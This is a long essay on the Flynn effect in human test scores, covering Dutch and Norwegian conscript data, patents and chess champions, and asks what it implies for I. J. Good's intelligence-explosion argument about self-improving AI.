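# Rising human intelligence scores and education: did better minds speed up innovation, and what does that say about self-improving AI?

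## The argument and the measures it rests on

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade over the twentieth century in most of the countries where psychologists measured them. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it across many countries in the 1980s. Over the same period, schooling spread to almost everyone, children ate better, and far more people went to work in research. So the minds that make discoveries seem to have improved, and it makes sense to ask how much that helped people make discoveries.

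Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems able to do AI research build more capable systems, which then build still more capable ones, and progress keeps accelerating. Some sceptics reply that human intelligence scores have already risen without causing such an explosion. The strength of this argument depends on what the tests measured, how much of the rise was real, and whether the gains helped produce further gains.

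### Good's claim and the sceptic's reply

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines". Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

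A machine better than people at everything is, almost by definition, also better at designing machines. It is much less obvious that one better design leads to another, and then another, without the improvements running out. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) notes that Good's text only implies this repetition, in which each system builds the next. Each system could be better than the last and the series could still level off just above where it began, if the improvements shrink fast enough. Good's passage assumes, without stating it, something like what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis": a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design (quoted in Yudkowsky 2013, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*).

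The science fiction writer Ted Chiang doubted that AI would improve itself recursively in a March 2021 New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Chiang asked what recursive self-improvement, meaning improvement of the thing that does the improving, would look like in people of a given IQ. For example, someone with an IQ of 130 might work out how to raise another person to 140, who could then find a way to raise someone else to 150, and so on. Nobody has seen this happen. Clever people teach, write and invent, but they have not found a technique for producing even cleverer people. According to *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply that accepts most of the essay, Chiang thinks recursive self-improvement does happen, but only at the level of human civilisation as a whole.

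If that is right, the effect should show up in periods when whole populations became more capable, most obviously the twentieth century. More capable people should have discovered more, and their discoveries in medicine, farming or teaching should have made the next generation more capable still, with the gains growing over time. The century doesn't look much like that. Flynn once asked why large score gains in the Netherlands had brought no cultural renaissance, and scores have since fallen in several countries, including Norway.

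### Four links

For the twentieth century to count as a fair trial of Good's idea, four things have to be true:

1. Test scores rose.
2. Real ability rose with them.
3. Greater ability produced more discovery.
4. Discovery raised ability again.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a one percent change in an input. It shows that the strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so every step matters. If one percent more ability yields 0.8 percent more discovery, and one percent more discovery yields 0.5 percent more ability, then one trip round the loop returns 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the original gain. If either elasticity were zero, the loop would return nothing, however large the other was.

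The absence of an intelligence explosion counts against Good's claim only if rising scores reflected real gains in ability. If people just got better at taking tests, the minds that make discoveries did not improve, and the century did not test the claim. If people did become more able and discovery still did not speed up, the sceptic has a strong point. Something other than ability was holding discovery back, perhaps money, equipment or the difficulty of the remaining problems, and it might hold back machines too.

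If abler people did discover more but their discoveries could do little to raise anyone's ability, the human loop never closed. We would then expect no explosion among people, even if one is possible among machines, whose designers can alter them directly. Yudkowsky argues along these lines. The sceptic's case is strongest if all four links held and growth still didn't run away, because then the loop was complete but too weak.

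The link between ability and discovery is hard to check. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, mention that other researchers have cited growing numbers of scientific articles and patents, and the younger ages of top chess players, as real-world signs of rising intelligence. But more articles may only reflect more authors. Conversely, if problems get harder as the easy ones run out, abler researchers could be making a real difference while the pace of discovery stays flat. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this effect in its condition for a self-sustaining loop, which is that the feedback has to make up for the research productivity lost as the frontier gets harder. By that condition, the speed of growth alone doesn't establish whether a loop is self-sustaining.

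### How strong the feedback must be

The arithmetic of feedback is short. Suppose some outside cause, such as better food, raises ability by one point, and that each point gained returns a fraction *f* of a point in the next round. The returned *f* brings back *f* × *f* in the round after that, and so on, so the total is

S = 1 + f + f² + f³ + …

The terms after the first 1 add up to *f* times the whole series, so S = 1 + fS, which gives S = 1/(1 − f) as long as *f* is below one. With *f* = 0.5, the original point grows to a total of two points. With *f* = 1, every round adds another full point and the total has no limit. If *f* is above one, each round adds more than the round before.

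| Share returned each round, *f* | First gain plus three returns | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 1 | 4.0 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 4.6 | no limit |

Yudkowsky illustrates the threshold with the first human-made critical nuclear reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction's growth depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. While *k* was below one, the neutron count rose and then levelled off each time Enrico Fermi's team drew the control rod out a little further. At *k* = 1.0006, the count kept rising and doubled every two minutes. It rose this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the pile had reached the same *k* on its immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

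The time each round takes matters as well as the strength of the feedback. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the generation time. Among people it is almost literally a generation, since a child who benefits from better food or schooling takes about twenty-five years to become a working adult. A century therefore holds perhaps four rounds. The middle column of the table shows that after four rounds, a loop that will eventually die out (*f* = 0.9) has produced 3.4 points, and one that will run away (*f* = 1.1) has produced 4.6. It would be hard to tell these apart with data as rough as test scores. A hundred years without an explosion is therefore decent evidence against a loop well above the threshold, but weak evidence about one close to it. Some improvements take effect in less than a generation, since a new drug or a better instrument can help researchers who are already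 at work.

Cunningham and colleagues use a slightly different measure. They ask how the rate of improvement responds to the level already reached when outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, are held fixed. The threshold is again one, but below it growth slows instead of stopping. They report that the figure is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has required ever more research effort. They also attempt a rough calculation for AI using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of what models can do. Acceleration would sustain itself only if a one-unit rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual effect has been around 9 percent since the launch of coding agents and is rising.

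### What an IQ score is

IQ measures how well someone does on a test relative to other people. The makers of a test norm it by giving it to a large sample that represents the population, then rescaling the scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15. About two thirds of people then fall between 85 and 115, and about 95 percent between 70 and 130. Someone who scores 115 did better than roughly 84 percent of the sample.

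An IQ of 115 doesn't mean that a person has 15 percent more of anything than someone who scores 100, because intelligence has no agreed unit like the centimetre. Ord raises the same difficulty for machines. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they could still disagree about what numbers to attach to the ranks, and progress that looks steady on one reasonable scale can look explosive on another. In chess, for example, a steady rise in rating points is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. When someone remarks that IQ gains were linear and never accelerated, that linearity is partly a result of the scale used.

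Norming also hides the Flynn effect, because publishers reset the average score to 100 with each new edition. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) describes the two ways to recover it. Researchers can give an old and a new edition to the same people, who tend to score lower on the new one because its norms come from a more recent, higher-scoring sample. Or they can give one unchanged test to successive generations. The first method can mislead when the editions differ in content, and the second when the samples differ in makeup. Giangrande and colleagues applied both methods to 1,187 twins from the Louisville, Kentucky, area, who were tested between the ages of 7 and 15 from 1957 to 1999, and found the rise with both.

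Mental tests draw on different kinds of ability. Fluid ability is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the next number in a series. Crystallised ability is the ability to use what one has learned, such as vocabulary or the capitals of countries. People who do well on tests of one tend to do well on tests of the other, and on most other mental tests. The general factor, or *g*, is the statistical factor that accounts for this overlap. A test's *g*-loading is how strongly it correlates with *g*, which varies from test to test.

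### How large the gains were

Pietschnig and Voracek combined 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people from 1909 to 2013. The gains in intelligence scores varied a lot by type of test.

| Type of ability | What the items ask for | Average gain per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Reasoning with little prior knowledge | 4.1 points |
| Spatial | Turning shapes in the mind | 3.0 points |
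| Full-scale (a mixed battery) | A range of tasks | 2.8 points |
| Crystallised | Vocabulary and learned facts | 2.1 points |

Over the whole period, full-scale scores rose by about two standard deviations, or 30 points. They rose by around 0.7 points a year between the world wars and 0.2 during the Second World War, and the rise slowed again after the 1970s. On crystallised tests it had nearly stopped by the late 1980s. *The Flynn Effect* (Trahan and colleagues, 2014) found a similar average of 2.93 points a decade on the Stanford–Binet and Wechsler tests, but no sign of slowing. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a newer meta-analysis from the University of Vienna, covers more than 3,000 score changes up to 2025 and sorts them into much narrower abilities. Depending on the ability, the yearly change ranges from a loss of 0.11 points to a gain of 0.30.

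Some of the 30-point rise between 1909 and 2013 must be something other than a general improvement of the mind. By the norms of 2013, the average person of 1909 would score about 70, a level at which psychologists begin to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability, and hardly anyone believes that the average person was that impaired. The dispute is over how much of the rise was general improvement.

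Pietschnig and Voracek conclude that the gains were not gains in *g*, because scores rose most on the tests least related to it. Their conclusion depends on a ranking of whole domains, which places crystallised tests nearest to *g* and fluid tests furthest from it. Giangrande and colleagues estimated the loadings for each subtest and reached a milder conclusion, that gains were not strictly proportional to *g*-loadings. Gains were larger than expected on the non-verbal subtests and smaller than expected on the verbal ones. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, a study of Austrian data from 2005 to 2018, reports that scores rose while correlations between tests weakened, which might mean that people improved at separate skills. Giangrande and colleagues caution against reading too much into such patterns, because correlations can weaken for reasons unrelated to the average level of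 *g*.

Part of the rise also comes from how people take tests. Pietschnig and Voracek cite studies in which a greater willingness to guess explained some of the gain, though substantial gains remained after the researchers corrected for it. A more basic worry is that the tests may lack measurement invariance, which means relating to the underlying ability in the same way in every generation. For example, a word that was common in 1950 and is rare now makes a vocabulary item harder for young people whose verbal ability is no worse. The Vienna meta-analysis finds that failures of invariance substantially affect the recorded changes and limit what anyone can infer from them. I consider the sceptic's second link, that real ability rose with the scores, partly established. Ability probably rose to some degree, but almost certainly by less than 30 points.

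### Schooling, researchers and productivity

The change in schooling is easier to establish. Human Progress, a website that collects long-run data, puts the world average for adults aged 25 to 64 at about half a year of school in 1870. Even in France and the United Kingdom the average was under a year, while in Switzerland and the United States it was as much as four. The economists Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee estimate that the world average had reached 8.56 years by 2010, including 4.85 years of primary school. *Average years of schooling* (Our World in Data, 2025) warns that these figures count only time in classrooms and leave out the quality of teaching and anything people learn elsewhere. More than half of the 2010 total was primary school, so much of the expansion taught people to read and calculate rather than to do research.

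The research workforce also grew, which complicates any comparison. Twice as many researchers could make twice as many discoveries without being any more capable than their predecessors.

Economists usually measure discovery by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Suppose an economy's output grows by 3 percent in a year, while hours worked grow by 1 percent and the stock of machines and buildings by 3 percent. If labour earns two thirds of national income and capital one third, the extra labour accounts for about 0.7 points of the growth and the extra capital for 1 point. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity. Economists interpret that remainder as better technology, but it also includes the effects of better management, workers moving from farms to factories, and measurement errors. It can also miss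 discoveries, because a proof with no commercial use does not change it and an invention may take decades to affect it.

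## Dutch conscripts, 1952 to 1982: large score gains and no visible surge in invention

James Flynn was the first to try to check rising test scores against a country's record of discovery. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, a 2007 magazine article, he recalled that a Dutch researcher sent him data in November 1984 showing enormous gains among young men in a single generation. Flynn published the Dutch results with those of 13 other countries in "Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations" (1987). He argued that a real rise in intelligence on this scale would have transformed Dutch science and culture. He found no sign of this, so he concluded that the test did not measure intelligence.

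### What 20 points do to the top of the curve

The average score of Dutch conscripts on Raven's Progressive Matrices rose by 20 points between 1952 and 1982. The military tested almost every young man at about the age of 18, so changes in who took the test can explain little of the rise. Each item shows a pattern of shapes with a gap, and the test-taker picks the piece that fits. Because the items require no vocabulary or school knowledge, psychologists expected scores to hold steady while schools changed. Arthur Jensen, a leading researcher on the general factor, told Flynn that Raven's would show no gains over time, and Flynn admits in *Searching for Justice* (1999) that he also expected negligible gains.

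Flynn then worked out how many very high scorers a gain of that size implies. If the 1952 men have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 130 is two standard deviations above average, and on a normal curve 2.27 percent of men score higher. Adding 20 points to everyone's score raises the average to 120, so 130 is only two thirds of a standard deviation above it, and a quarter of all men score higher.

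| Score, on 1952 norms | Share above it in 1952 | Share above it in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2.27% | 25.25% |
| 150 | 0.04% | 2.27% |

The share of men scoring above 130 grows elevenfold, and the share above 150 grows more than fiftyfold. In a year group of 100,000 men, the number above 150 would rise from about 43 to about 2,275. The proportional increase is largest at the highest scores, where people tend to look for great scientists.

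### The missing renaissance

Flynn reasoned that a country with that many brilliant young people should be having a "cultural renaissance" too large to overlook. French scores had also risen a great deal, and he searched French and Dutch newspapers and magazines for any mention of such a renaissance. He found "not a single reference to a dramatic increase in genius" or in mathematical and scientific discovery, as quoted in *Searching the real world for signs of rising population intelligence* (Howard, 2001). Nobody was writing about a wave of gifted children, and teachers were not saying that their pupils had become brilliant. Patents had fallen to between 60 and 65 percent of their 1960s rate.

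Flynn concluded that Raven's measures only a correlate of intelligence, one with a weak causal link to it. He compared the test to judging a city's population by its area. At any one time, ranking cities by area gives much the same order as ranking them by population. But a city that doubles its area in thirty years has not necessarily doubled its population, because cars and suburbs let the same number of people spread out. Jensen later made a similar comparison with shadows. Someone who measures people's shadows at noon will rank them correctly by height, but if they measure again in the late afternoon, they will think everyone has grown.

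The argument assumes that more intelligence would have produced more discovery. Without that assumption, Flynn's observations are compatible with a real rise in intelligence and some other limit on discovery. But anyone who cites the Netherlands as a country that became more intelligent without discovering more has to reject Flynn's own account.

### If the top gained less than the middle

Flynn calculated the figures in his table by shifting the whole normal curve up 20 points, and nobody counted the men who actually scored above 150. The figures change drastically if high scorers gained less than low scorers, because the scores would then be less spread out and have a smaller standard deviation. In every row below, the average still rises from 100 to 120.

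| Standard deviation in 1982 | Share above 130 | Share above 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (everyone gains 20 points) | 25.25% | 2.27% |
| 12 | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| 9 | 13.3% | 0.04% |

If the standard deviation is 9, a man who would have scored 70 gains 32 points, one who would have scored 130 gains 8, and one who would have scored 150 gains nothing. The average conscript improves as much as in Flynn's version, but the share of potential geniuses, those scoring above 150, is the same as in 1952.

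Flynn later reported that the Dutch gains were uniform across the whole distribution of scores, in a passage quoted in Bet On It's *The Flynn Effect vs. the Greatest Minds in History*. That favours the first row of the table. But an even gain across the bulk of the scores is weak evidence about the most able man in two thousand, and a later section examines whether the gains reached people at that level. The Bet On It post doubts that they did over the longer run, because it finds the best minds of the twentieth century no more brilliant than Hume, Gauss or Aristotle, although they came from a far larger population. The post concedes that this is a personal impression, and it may be a better guide to reputations than to ability.

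### Too early to look

People seldom patent anything at 18. If a typical inventor is about 40, the men tested in 1982, who were born around 1964, reached that age around 2004, seventeen years after Flynn's paper came out. An inventor who was 40 in 1985 had been 18 in 1963. If Dutch scores rose steadily, at two thirds of a point a year, the average had by then gone up by only about 7 points since 1952. That shift raises the share scoring above 150 from 0.04 percent to about 0.2 percent, a fivefold increase, which is large but far less than fiftyfold.

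The delay weakens Flynn's argument less than it seems to, because it applies to his baseline too. Someone who was 40 in 1965 was 18 in 1943. If Dutch scores were already rising at the same rate in the 1940s, the inventors of 1985 would have scored about 13 points higher than the inventors of 1965, and the share scoring above 150 on the older group's norms would have been about seventeen times as large. The Dutch series begins in 1952, so it doesn't show how fast scores rose before then. A slower rise is plausible, since Pietschnig and Voracek's worldwide figures show gains falling to 0.2 points a year during the Second World War.

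### What the patent counts were counting

The fall in patents is probably the weakest evidence in Flynn's case, although it looks like the hardest. After the European Patent Office opened in 1978, an inventor could file one application there for protection in several countries, including the Netherlands, instead of applying to the Dutch office. Parliament revised the Dutch Patents Act to fit the new system, with effect from 1 February 1979, according to a notice from the European Patent Office (1979). By 1992, applicants filed "a mere 750" national applications, as the legal news site Mondaq reported. That figure is a poor measure of Dutch inventiveness because it leaves out applications to the European office, where the Dutch filed 7,327 in 2006.

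The new office can explain only the later part of the decline Flynn reported, since applications take years to become patents. But patents were falling in many countries before the office could have had much effect. Griliches (1989), in *Patents*, notes that American grants peaked around 1970 and then declined through most of the decade, with similar trends worldwide except in Japan. *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* traces the American decline largely to tight budgets at the Patent Office, which limited how many applications its staff could process. The Dutch had also changed their procedure for granting patents in the 1960s, the decade Flynn used as his baseline (BIRPI, *Industrial Property*, 1965). Such a change can raise or lower the number of grants even if the number of inventions stays the same.

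Later patent figures allow a rough check on the men tested in 1982. In 2006, when they were about 42, Dutch applicants filed 7,327 European patent applications, over 400 fewer than the year before, according to DutchNews.nl's *Fewer patent applications, more success* (2007). In 2025, when inventors of that age had been born in the early 1980s, the total was 7,006, according to IO+'s *Record number of patents, but the Netherlands is losing ground*. These totals are sensitive to one company's policy, because Philips alone filed 4,425 applications in 2006, more than any other company in the world.

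These counts are all too crude to detect a moderate effect. If the score gains had made the Dutch a fifth more inventive, changes in filing routes, budgets and company policies would have hidden the increase. But an elevenfold or fiftyfold surge would have been visible despite any plausible counting error, so Flynn was right that the renaissance implied by his table never came. The gains may still have had a smaller effect on invention.

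### The teacher and the football fan

In *Searching for Justice* (1999), Flynn no longer wanted to argue about patents and rested his case on everyday life. He asked the reader to imagine a woman with an IQ of 110 who taught in the Netherlands from 1952 to 1982. At the start, she would have been brighter than 75 percent of her senior students. By 1967 the average student would have been her equal, and by 1982, 75 percent would have been brighter than she was. Flynn had noticed his own students growing taller than he was, but he doubted that Dutch teachers had seen a similar change in intelligence.

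The result is equally odd when the Dutch men of 1952 are scored on 1982 norms. Their average IQ is 80, and almost 40 percent of them fall below 75. Jensen had written that someone with an IQ of 75 or below may be a keen baseball fan yet be unsure how many players are on a team. Flynn asks whether 40 percent of Dutch men in 1952 were really unable to understand football.

These examples avoid the problems with the inventors' ages and the patent office. They are convincing evidence that the men of 1952 were not, in every respect, what a score of 80 suggests today, but much weaker evidence that nothing useful had improved. Teachers judge students mainly by how they handle school subjects, and scores had barely changed on the tests closest to those subjects. Flynn based his later explanation on this unevenness in the gains.

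### Scientific spectacles

The clearest evidence comes from American children who took the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a set of ten short tests that psychologists have used since 1947. Over 55 years, scores rose by 24 points on the Similarities subtest, in which children say what two things have in common. Gains were only around 3 points on Vocabulary, Arithmetic and Information. Flynn suggests that a boy in 1900, asked about a dog and a rabbit, would have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a boy in 2007 would say that both are mammals. The mammal answer earns full marks and the hunting answer earns none, even though the boy in 1900 may well have known more about dogs and rabbits.

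In Flynn's account, people had learned to look at the world through "scientific spectacles". They habitually sort things into abstract classes and apply logic to symbols and to situations they have never encountered. The first habit raises scores on Similarities, and the second raises scores on Raven's, where the shapes don't refer to anything. Flynn held that people in 1900 had minds of the same quality but used them on practical matters. On this view, Raven's lacks measurement invariance, because part of the score gap between generations comes from familiarity with a style of thinking.

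Flynn also explains how skills can improve at different rates over time while remaining correlated at any given moment. For example, people who are good at sprinting tend to be good at the high jump. If sprinting becomes fashionable and the high jump does not, sprint times will improve and jumps will stay the same, although the same people will still do well at both. This is a better answer than the one he gave in 1987 because it identifies what changed, whereas the comparison with city areas showed only that something might have changed.

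In the new account, Flynn is less dismissive of the gains. He writes that people have become much better at solving problems on the spot without a rule to follow, which sounds like a useful skill for a researcher. But other skills researchers need did not improve as much. American pupils aged about 9 and 13 made gains in mathematics worth almost 7 IQ points between 1973 and 2000, but these disappeared by the last year of high school. Flynn's hypothesis is that children learned to calculate earlier but got no better at mathematical reasoning. That would explain the lack of a surge in mathematics.

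Flynn argues that the spread of science changed how people think, and that their scores rose as a result. This reverses the cause and effect that the Dutch test was supposed to examine, which was whether cleverer people do more science. He lists concepts that entered educated speech as scholars developed them, such as natural selection (1864), the control group (1875) and the placebo (1938), and argues that each gives its user a new way to analyse an argument. This is a case of discovery improving thought, though Flynn thinks the concepts are badly underused because specialised university courses teach each student only a few of them.

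Flynn and the economist William Dickens describe another feedback loop, the "social multiplier", in which people improve their own performance to keep up with those around them, which raises the average that others try to match. This loop could turn a small initial change into large gains. But it operates through jobs, schooling and conversation, and would work just as well without new scientific discoveries.

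### Howard's other indicators

The psychologist Robert Howard thought Flynn had given up on real-world evidence too soon. In a 2001 paper, Howard gathered several indicators and argued that most of them fit a real rise in intelligence.

The share of American schoolchildren in special education for an intellectual disability fell from 2.2 percent of enrolment in 1976–77 to 1.3 percent two decades later. Over the same years schools labelled many more children "learning disabled", a description that parents find easier to accept, so some of the fall may be relabelling. Outdated test norms also distort such counts. Flynn calculates that the proportion of American children who scored low enough for the diagnosis swung from 1 in 23 in 1949 to 1 in 213 in 1989, mainly because of when publishers updated the norms.

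Scientific output is more relevant evidence. The number of articles in the Science Citation Index, a database of research journals, rose hugely between 1955 and 1997, and Howard cites this growth against Flynn's claim that no boom had occurred. But the growth came from more people writing papers. The number of authors rose even faster than the number of articles, and articles per author fell from 0.97 to 0.77, partly because more papers had several authors.

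Howard also reports that the United States granted 48,871 patents in 1963 and 121,697 in 1996. Gobet, Campitelli and Waters object in *Rise of Human Intelligence* that these totals include patents granted to foreigners. They fitted a trend line to his figures for patents from American sources per 100,000 Americans, and it sloped slightly downwards. They add that too many other factors affect patents for the trend to prove much either way.

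Howard's most direct test was a survey of 306 teachers around Sydney who had started work in 1979 or earlier. Only 10 percent thought their pupils' general intelligence had risen since 1979, and 74 percent thought it had stayed the same. On practical sense, or "street-smartness", 64 percent saw an increase. Howard suggests that falling motivation, which 65 percent of the teachers reported, was hiding a real rise in ability. That is possible, but a plain reading of the survey supports Flynn. Howard could reach teachers only through their principals, and most of the 198 schools he contacted sent nothing back, which weakens the sample.

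### Younger chess champions

Howard's best evidence comes from chess. The rules stay the same, anyone can enter most tournaments, and the international federation, FIDE, has rated players by their results since 1970. If each generation is more able than the last, players should beat their elders at ever younger ages. *Preliminary real-world evidence that average human intelligence really is rising* (Howard, 1999) found that they did. The median age of the top 50 players fell from 38 in the 1970s to 29 in 1995, according to the abstract reprinted by the economics site Econlib (2008).

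Chess players also began to reach the top level younger. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, at fifteen and a half in 1958, and his record stood until 1991. Four players broke the record between 1991 and 1997, and in 1999 Bu Xiangzhi became a grandmaster before turning 14. Teenagers made up 3 percent of new grandmasters in the 1970s and about 15 percent in the 1990s. The trend was much weaker in bridge and go, the two other games Howard examined. Their top players became somewhat younger for a while, but the decline in age stopped early and in places reversed.

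Gobet and colleagues accept that young players were taking over but offer more ordinary explanations. ChessBase, the first widely used computer database of games, went on sale in 1987, shortly before the records began to fall. The four players who broke Fischer's record between 1991 and 1997 had all started playing at 4 or 7, while the best players born earlier in the century started at about 9 on average. The number of tournaments in ChessBase grew from 871 in the 1970s to 8,120 in the 1990s, although better record-keeping may account for some of that. Organisers also cut thinking time and rest days, which favours the young.

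Growth in the number of players would also have lowered age records, even if the population's ability had never changed. If one child in 10,000 can become a grandmaster before turning 15, a pool of 5,000 children will probably contain none, and a pool of 100,000 will contain about ten. The FIDE list grew from about 600 players in 1971 to about 18,000 in 2001, with the same minimum rating.

The timing is also a problem for Howard's argument. IQ scores rose fairly steadily for most of the century, but the age of the best chess players hardly changed until about 1970 and then fell quickly. He suggests that rising intelligence may have reached a "critical mass" around then, but he gives no independent evidence for this. His argument also assumes that chess strength depends heavily on intelligence. Gobet and colleagues knew of no study in which stronger adult players had outscored weaker ones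 on a psychological test, and *How intellectual is chess?* (2006) argues that world-class players are not intellectually exceptional.

Howard (2005), in *Objective evidence of rising population ability*, answered with all the chess rating lists and some data going back to 1880. He confirmed that the age effect appeared only after 1970 and was concentrated among the very best players. He thought a change in the chess environment was unlikely, because top players did not seem to be practising more and still peaked at about 35. He inferred that the pool of natural talent had improved.

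Later work leans the other way. In *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) used a chess computer to judge the quality of individual moves, which avoids the quirks of ratings. They analysed 24,000 games, according to the magazine Nautilus. Players improved steadily through the twentieth century, and those born later reached their best at younger ages. Rising intelligence would produce such a difference between birth cohorts, but so would earlier and better training. Strittmatter and colleagues think greater experience can account for the shift, possibly because digital tools changed how players train.

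In *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, Howard (2026) now writes that top players really have become stronger, "perhaps partly" because computers speed up the growth of expertise. He puts the peak age at around 30. He also finds that the median number of rated games a player needs to become a grandmaster has risen steadily. If greater natural talent were the main cause of the improvement, young players should need fewer games to reach the title. They reach it at a younger age because they play more games in fewer years.

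## Norwegian conscripts since 1954: scores that rose, levelled off and fell

The Dutch scores that Flynn studied end in 1982, when they were still rising. Norway's armed forces have tested young men since 1954, and their records cover a peak in the early 1990s and the decline that followed. The records also show which skills changed and let researchers compare brothers.

### Three tests with different histories

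The Norwegian conscript test has three parts. The figure matrices are modelled on Raven's matrices, the test that Dutch conscripts took. In word similarities, conscripts look for words with the same meaning. The mathematics part has arithmetic and simple algebra problems written out in words. Conscripts get 20 minutes for 36 matrices, 6 minutes for 54 word items and 25 minutes for 30 mathematics problems, according to *Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test* (Helland-Riise, Norrøne and Andersson, 2024). The armed forces combine the results into one score on a nine-step scale, which researchers convert to IQ points.

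Only the matrices and word sections of the test have stayed the same since 1954, though researchers often describe the whole test as unchanged. Jon Martin Sundet reports in *The Flynn Effect in Families* (2014) that the armed forces modernised the mathematics problems in 1963 and switched them to multiple choice in the early 1990s, close to the year when scores peaked. Because multiple choice lets people guess, the switch probably raised mathematics scores if it affected them at all. Either way, it makes comparisons across those years rough.

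Sundet had total scores for about 50,000 men born in 1938–40 and 930,000 born between 1950 and 1985. The table shows average scores for men from families of two sizes, based on the 1954 norms.

| Birth years | Two children | Six or more children |
|---|---|---|
| 1938–40 | 106.3 | 96.3 |
| 1950–52 | 110.1 | 103.4 |
| 1962–64 | 110.9 | 104.2 |
| 1974–76 | 112.5 | 106.9 |
| 1983–85 | 110.5 | 106.4 |

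The largest gains came between the men born just before the war and those born around 1950. After that the rise was uneven. Scores rose by about 0.32 points a year for men born between 1950 and 1956, hardly moved for those born between 1960 and 1965, and fell by 0.18 points a year for those born between 1976 and 1983.

Men from the largest families gained over 10 points from the first group to the peak, and men from two-child families gained about 6. Sundet suggests that poverty before and during the war had hurt large families most, so they had more to gain from better food, free health care and improved schools. The shift towards smaller families accounts for about a fifth of the early rise. Much of the Norwegian gain came from the disappearance of low scores, so the average is a poor guide to how scores changed among the most able.

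The total score combines three parts of the test that did not rise and fall together. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) finds that the rise up to 1993 came mainly from the matrices, and that the later decline came from words and mathematics. Matrices scores have stayed level since the peak, while mathematics scores have dropped below their 1957 level, according to a summary posted under the same title on the forum of RiotIQ, a test company.

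### What brothers reveal about the cause

The economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg asked whether the decline came from a change in which families were having children. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), they analysed about 730,000 scores from men born between 1962 and 1991. Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber* reports that the average rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. Bratsberg and Rogeberg used a different scale from Sundet, so the levels are not comparable, but the timing agrees, since men born in 1975 took the test at about 18, in 1993.

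Some researchers had proposed that scores were falling because parents with low ability had more children than others, making genes that favour high scores rarer. This would lower the average by changing the mix of families, but it would not make younger brothers score worse than older ones. Full brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, and those born later do not, on average, inherit fewer of the genes that favour high scores.

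Younger brothers tend to score a little below older ones in any period, so the comparison has to allow for this. If a changing mix of families caused the decline, the usual gap should stay the same. If something in boys' surroundings was getting worse from year to year, the gap should be larger than usual and grow with the number of years between the brothers.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, explain how they separated the two possibilities. They measured the trend across families by comparing first-born sons born in different years, and the trend within families by comparing brothers after removing the usual effect of birth order. The two trends were almost identical.

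| Birth years | Yearly change across families | Yearly change within families |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–75 | +0.18 points | +0.20 points |
| 1975–91 | −0.34 points | −0.33 points |

For example, if one brother was born in 1978 and the other in 1983, the younger would score about 1.7 points lower than birth order alone would predict.

The near-perfect match depends on statistical corrections. In a simpler analysis, scores within families also rose and then fell, but the fall was much smaller than across families. The match appeared once Bratsberg and Rogeberg allowed the effect of birth order to change over time and corrected for men with missing scores. More men had no score towards the end of the period, and because those men tended to have low-scoring brothers, their absence hid part of the decline. The yearly rates in the table imply a fall of about 5 points over sixteen years, but the average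 among men who took the test fell by only about 3.

The direction of the result is more certain than the exact match. Sundet describes an earlier comparison of brothers born between 1950 and 1985, in which the gap in scores between brothers followed the population trend whether scores were rising, level or falling.

These comparisons suggest that genes, immigration, parents' education and other factors that brothers share explain little of the change in scores. Bratsberg and Rogeberg considered changes in schooling, media use, and nutrition or health, as well as indirect social effects of immigration, as possible causes, but their data cannot distinguish among them. The data also do not show whether ability changed or only performance on this particular test, because a test that slowly goes out of date would also put the younger brother at a disadvantage.

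### Whether the scores meant the same thing in each year

Suppose a vocabulary test has ten words, and a man of average verbal ability in 1954 has an 80 percent chance of knowing each one, so he can expect to get 8 right. By 2000, two of the words have dropped out of everyday use, and a man with the same verbal ability has only a 30 percent chance of knowing each of those two. He can expect to get 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3 = 7 right. The average score has fallen by a point, although average verbal ability has not changed.

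This is a failure of measurement invariance. Researchers check for it by comparing people from different years who do equally well on the rest of the test. If the later group misses the same two words far more often, those words have become harder, and the raw scores from the two years are not comparable.

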